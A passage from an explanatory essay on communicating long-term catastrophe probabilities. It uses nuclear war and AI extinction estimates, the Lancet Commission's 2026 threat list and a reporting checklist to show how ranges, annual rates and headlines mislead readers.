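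| Set without weights | The annual rate could be 0.2%, 1% or 4.8%, and there is no basis for saying which is likelier |
| Probability with a confidence rating | There is a 16.5% chance within ten years (low confidence) |

A range is the easiest way to report uncertainty, but Rowe and Beard note that journalists and policymakers tend to reduce it to a single figure, such as its middle or one of its ends. A headline writer who sees "0.2% to 4.8%" can report only the 4.8%. Other readers see a wide range and decide that nobody knows enough about the risk for it to matter.

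Rowe and Beard argue that this second reaction is backwards. Their example is Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war between the United States and Russia, which they quote as giving 0.001% to 7% a year. They argue that an upper end of 7% is a reason to pay more attention to this risk than to one known to be low. That is right if evidence supports the upper end, but a high upper end can also come from ignorance, and the top of this range depends partly on the modelers' guesses about whether leaders would launch on a false alarm.

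Readers also need to know what a range represents. It could be the middle half of a group's answers, a 90% interval from a model, or the lowest and highest figures anyone has published, and these can differ greatly in width. Rowe and Beard call the range from 0.001% to 7% a 90% range, but it combines the low end of one version of the model with the high end of another. Each version's own 90% interval is narrower.

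A *confidence rating* describes how good the evidence is, separately from how likely something is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses a scale for each. Its likelihood scale assigns probability ranges to phrases, so "very unlikely" means a 0–10% chance. Its confidence scale rates findings from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

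The rating is most useful for predicting how far new evidence should move an estimate. In the earlier gamma prior example, two of the people had average annual rates of 0.47% and 1.42% after 81 quiet years, and the second held her estimate much more firmly. If a nuclear war broke out and they counted it by the same rule, the first person's estimate would triple to 1.4%, while the second's would rise by only a quarter, to 1.8%. "Low confidence" describes the first estimate well, but readers can easily take it to mean "low risk".

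The IPCC's words for probability are too coarse for annual rates of catastrophe. Gross's 2% a year and the superforecasters' 0.05% are both "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but over a century they come to 87% ("likely") and 5% (still "very unlikely").

### What a decision needs

One averaged probability can be enough for a single decision. Suppose a programme would halve the rate of nuclear war for ten years, and a government considers it worth the cost if it lowers the ten-year risk by at least five percentage points. The government gives the three rates equal weight.

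| Annual rate | Ten-year risk | Ten-year risk with the programme | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| 4.8% | 38.1% | 21.3% | 16.8 |
| Average | 16.5% | 9.1% | 7.5 |

The programme removes 7.5 points on average, so the government should pay for it. If the government must decide today, the spread of the rates doesn't matter, because it would make the same choice if it were certain that the programme removed 7.5 points.

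The spread does affect whether the government should first pay for research. If a study could reveal the true rate before the decision, the government would run the programme only at 4.8%, because at the other two rates the programme removes fewer than five points. It would gain 16.8 − 5 = 11.8 points in a third of cases and nothing in the rest, which averages 3.9 points. Without the study, it runs the programme in every case and gains an average of 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 points. The study is therefore worth up to about 1.5 points, or nearly a third of the programme's cost.

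No study of nuclear war could reveal the true rate, so this is an upper limit on the value of research. It also assumes that waiting for the study does no harm. If the programme were so cheap that cutting the risk by half a percentage point would justify it, the government should run it whichever of the three rates is true, and the study would be worth nothing to this decision. Research is valuable only when its possible answers would lead to different choices. To tell whether they would, the government needs the full distribution rather than a single probability of 16.5%.

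A distribution depends on weights that someone has to supply, and reporting the result to a decimal place can make those weights look better supported than they are. *Imprecise probability* means stating a set of probabilities without weighting them when the evidence doesn't justify any weights.

A set of rates without weights often doesn't settle a decision. If the programme has to remove five points, it is worthwhile at 4.8% a year but not at 0.2%, so the government needs another rule to decide. One common rule is to prepare for the worst case, which here means acting as if the rate were 4.8%. The decision then depends entirely on the highest rate anyone includes in the set. If the programme only has to remove half a point, it is worthwhile at all three rates, so the government doesn't need weights. A set is therefore a good way to find measures that people can support whatever rate they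 believe in.

Adam Elga raised a deeper objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one right after the other. You lose $10 on the first if the event happens and win $15 if it doesn't. The second reverses those payoffs. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if your probabilities for the event run from 10% to 90%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of that range, so it seems permissible to refuse both. Elga thinks no rational person who knew both bets were coming would do that.

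Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that you should judge the two bets together, and then you would take at least one. This works well when you know that both will be offered. Governments often don't know this, because they decide on treaties and budgets one at a time. They would do better to choose weights, state that these are a judgement, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

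### What official reports print

The UK government's National Risk Register scores the likelihood of each danger from 1 to 5. The score applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. The five scores correspond to probabilities of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These probabilities cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for deliberate attacks.

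The bands state the period they cover and avoid false precision. They widen as the probability rises, so they can separate small risks that a scale in steps of ten percentage points would lump together. But they don't suit projections over decades. The 2024 survey of nuclear experts had a median of 0.24% a year, which is 1.2% over five years. Gross's starting rate of 1% a year is 4.9% over the same period. Both fall in the 1–5% band, but over a century the first rate gives a risk of 21% and the second 63%. This is not a fault in the register, which is for planning emergency services over the next few years, but nobody should compound one of its bands over a century.

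A 2022 US law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND prepared in response, covers nuclear war, AI, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, and stressed that the quality of the evidence varies greatly between hazards. A claim that risk is rising is easier to defend than an estimate of its level, but a government can't tell from the direction alone whether the risk is going from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%.

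In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal, published a list of 17 threats. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission said two of them had "extinction potential" by 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons.

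At the launch, the commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem described the risk of extinction from these two threats as "non-zero". This is true but almost uninformative, because asteroids and supervolcanoes also carry a non-zero risk. The commission left those out because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100, so it evidently had some threshold in mind, but readers can't infer it from "non-zero".

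According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the commission did give figures for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It used the medians from the 2022 tournament described earlier, which were 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The commission was right to print both figures, because the gap between them is more informative than an average would be. The forecasts' age is a weakness, because both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

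To compare all 17 threats, the commission used *disability-adjusted life-years* (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, a threat's score is the difference in DALYs between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario from 2025 to 2100. Obesity scores 23.1 billion. The score is meant to show how much healthy life policy could still save, not how uncertain the estimate is. Dockrill notes that the scores can't be added together, because the commission calculated each one separately and the threats overlap.

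For rare disasters, the score also hides how likely the loss is and how large it would be. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives a figure of 10.4 billion healthy years for malicious AI, which it describes as theoretical because no malicious AI event has happened on a global scale. If this is an expected loss, it could mean that the world will almost certainly lose about 10 billion healthy years, or that there is a 3% chance of losing about 350 billion. A government would prepare very differently for these two cases. A report on a rare catastrophe should therefore give the probability and the severity separately, as well as their product.

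The commission's discussion of nuclear war is harder to turn into a probability. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes its count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Like other lists of near misses, this count is not enough by itself to estimate the rate of war. An editorial in the same journal called the likelihood of both dangers low, which could mean anything from one in a million to several per cent.

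Headlines then failed to convey the commission's estimates, as they had failed to convey Gross's. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) uses "could", which is accurate but would be equally accurate at 0.4% and at 40%. The Russian translation service ИноСМИ ran a German newspaper's article under the headline *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году. Нас поджидают 17 фатальных угроз* (2026), which begins "Humanity will disappear by 2100", although the highest figure the commission printed for extinction from AI was 3%.

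### A checklist

Anyone publishing a long-term risk can avoid most of these problems by stating eight things.

1. *The event.* Anderson sets the commission's figures for AI beside two others: a 25% chance, according to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation". Many outcomes could count as the first without being the second. For nuclear war, the event needs at least a minimum number of deaths.

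2. *The period.* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anderson calls this over three times the specialists' 3% for the whole century. Spread evenly, though, 3% by 2100 is only about 0.4% per decade, so for equal periods Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times as high.

3. *Whether the figure is an annual rate or a cumulative risk.* It is best to give both, because the annual rate is closer to what the forecaster actually judged and the cumulative figure is easier to take seriously.

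4. *Whether it is a median or a mean.* This applies to waiting times, such as Gross's 35 years, and to estimates pooled from a group. For a waiting time, "an even chance by 2060" is clearer than either word.

5. *The source.* Readers should know who made the estimate, when, and by what method. "Experts say 1%" could refer to a survey of 110 people or to one former official.

6. *The assumption about change.* Rowe and Beard assume, unless they state otherwise, that people will work about as hard to prevent a risk as they did when someone estimated it. If a long-run figure depends on that assumption, it should say so next to the number.

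7. *The range, and what it covers.* A 90% interval and the spread between published estimates are different things, and the true rate may lie outside either.

8. *What would change the estimate.* For nuclear war this could be a new treaty, a crisis between nuclear powers, or evidence about how past false alarms ended. The forecaster should say roughly how far each would move the number, so that others can check later whether it moved.

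A news story has no room for a paragraph on each point, but it can state the first three in one sentence and link to the rest.

### Gross's claim, rewritten

The table sets Gross's rates beside the medians of the 2024 survey, with the event each one describes.

| Source | Event | Annual rate | Within 35 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.05% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
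| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | The same | 0.24% | 8% | 17% |
| Gross's starting figure | Nuclear war, size not stated | 1% | 30% | 55% |
| Gross, 2026 | The same | 2% | 51% | 80% |

A fuller version of his claim might read as follows:

Estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons range from about 0.05% to 2% a year. If the risk stays constant, these rates imply a 2% to 51% chance over the next 35 years and a 4% to 80% chance over an 80-year lifetime. The lowest estimate is the median from a group of forecasters with good records, for a disaster that kills more than 10 million people. The highest is the physicist David Gross's rough judgement, for a nuclear war of unspecified size. New arms control agreements would be a reason to lower these figures, and a crisis between nuclear powers to raise them.

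The range of 2% to 51% runs from a survey median to one person's estimate, so it is not a confidence interval, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave rates well below 0.05%. The two estimates are also for different events, which may make the disagreement look larger than it is. Gross and the experts would agree if one nuclear war in eight would kill more than 10 million people. With that proportion, the range for a war that deadly would be about 2% to 8% over 35 years and 4% to 18% over 80 years. Nobody has measured the proportion, however, and Gross would probably put it much higher.

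An editor who wants to report only Gross's view can do so accurately with the headline "Physicist sees even odds of nuclear war by 2060". It is shorter than LADbible's headline and gives the event, the date and the probability.
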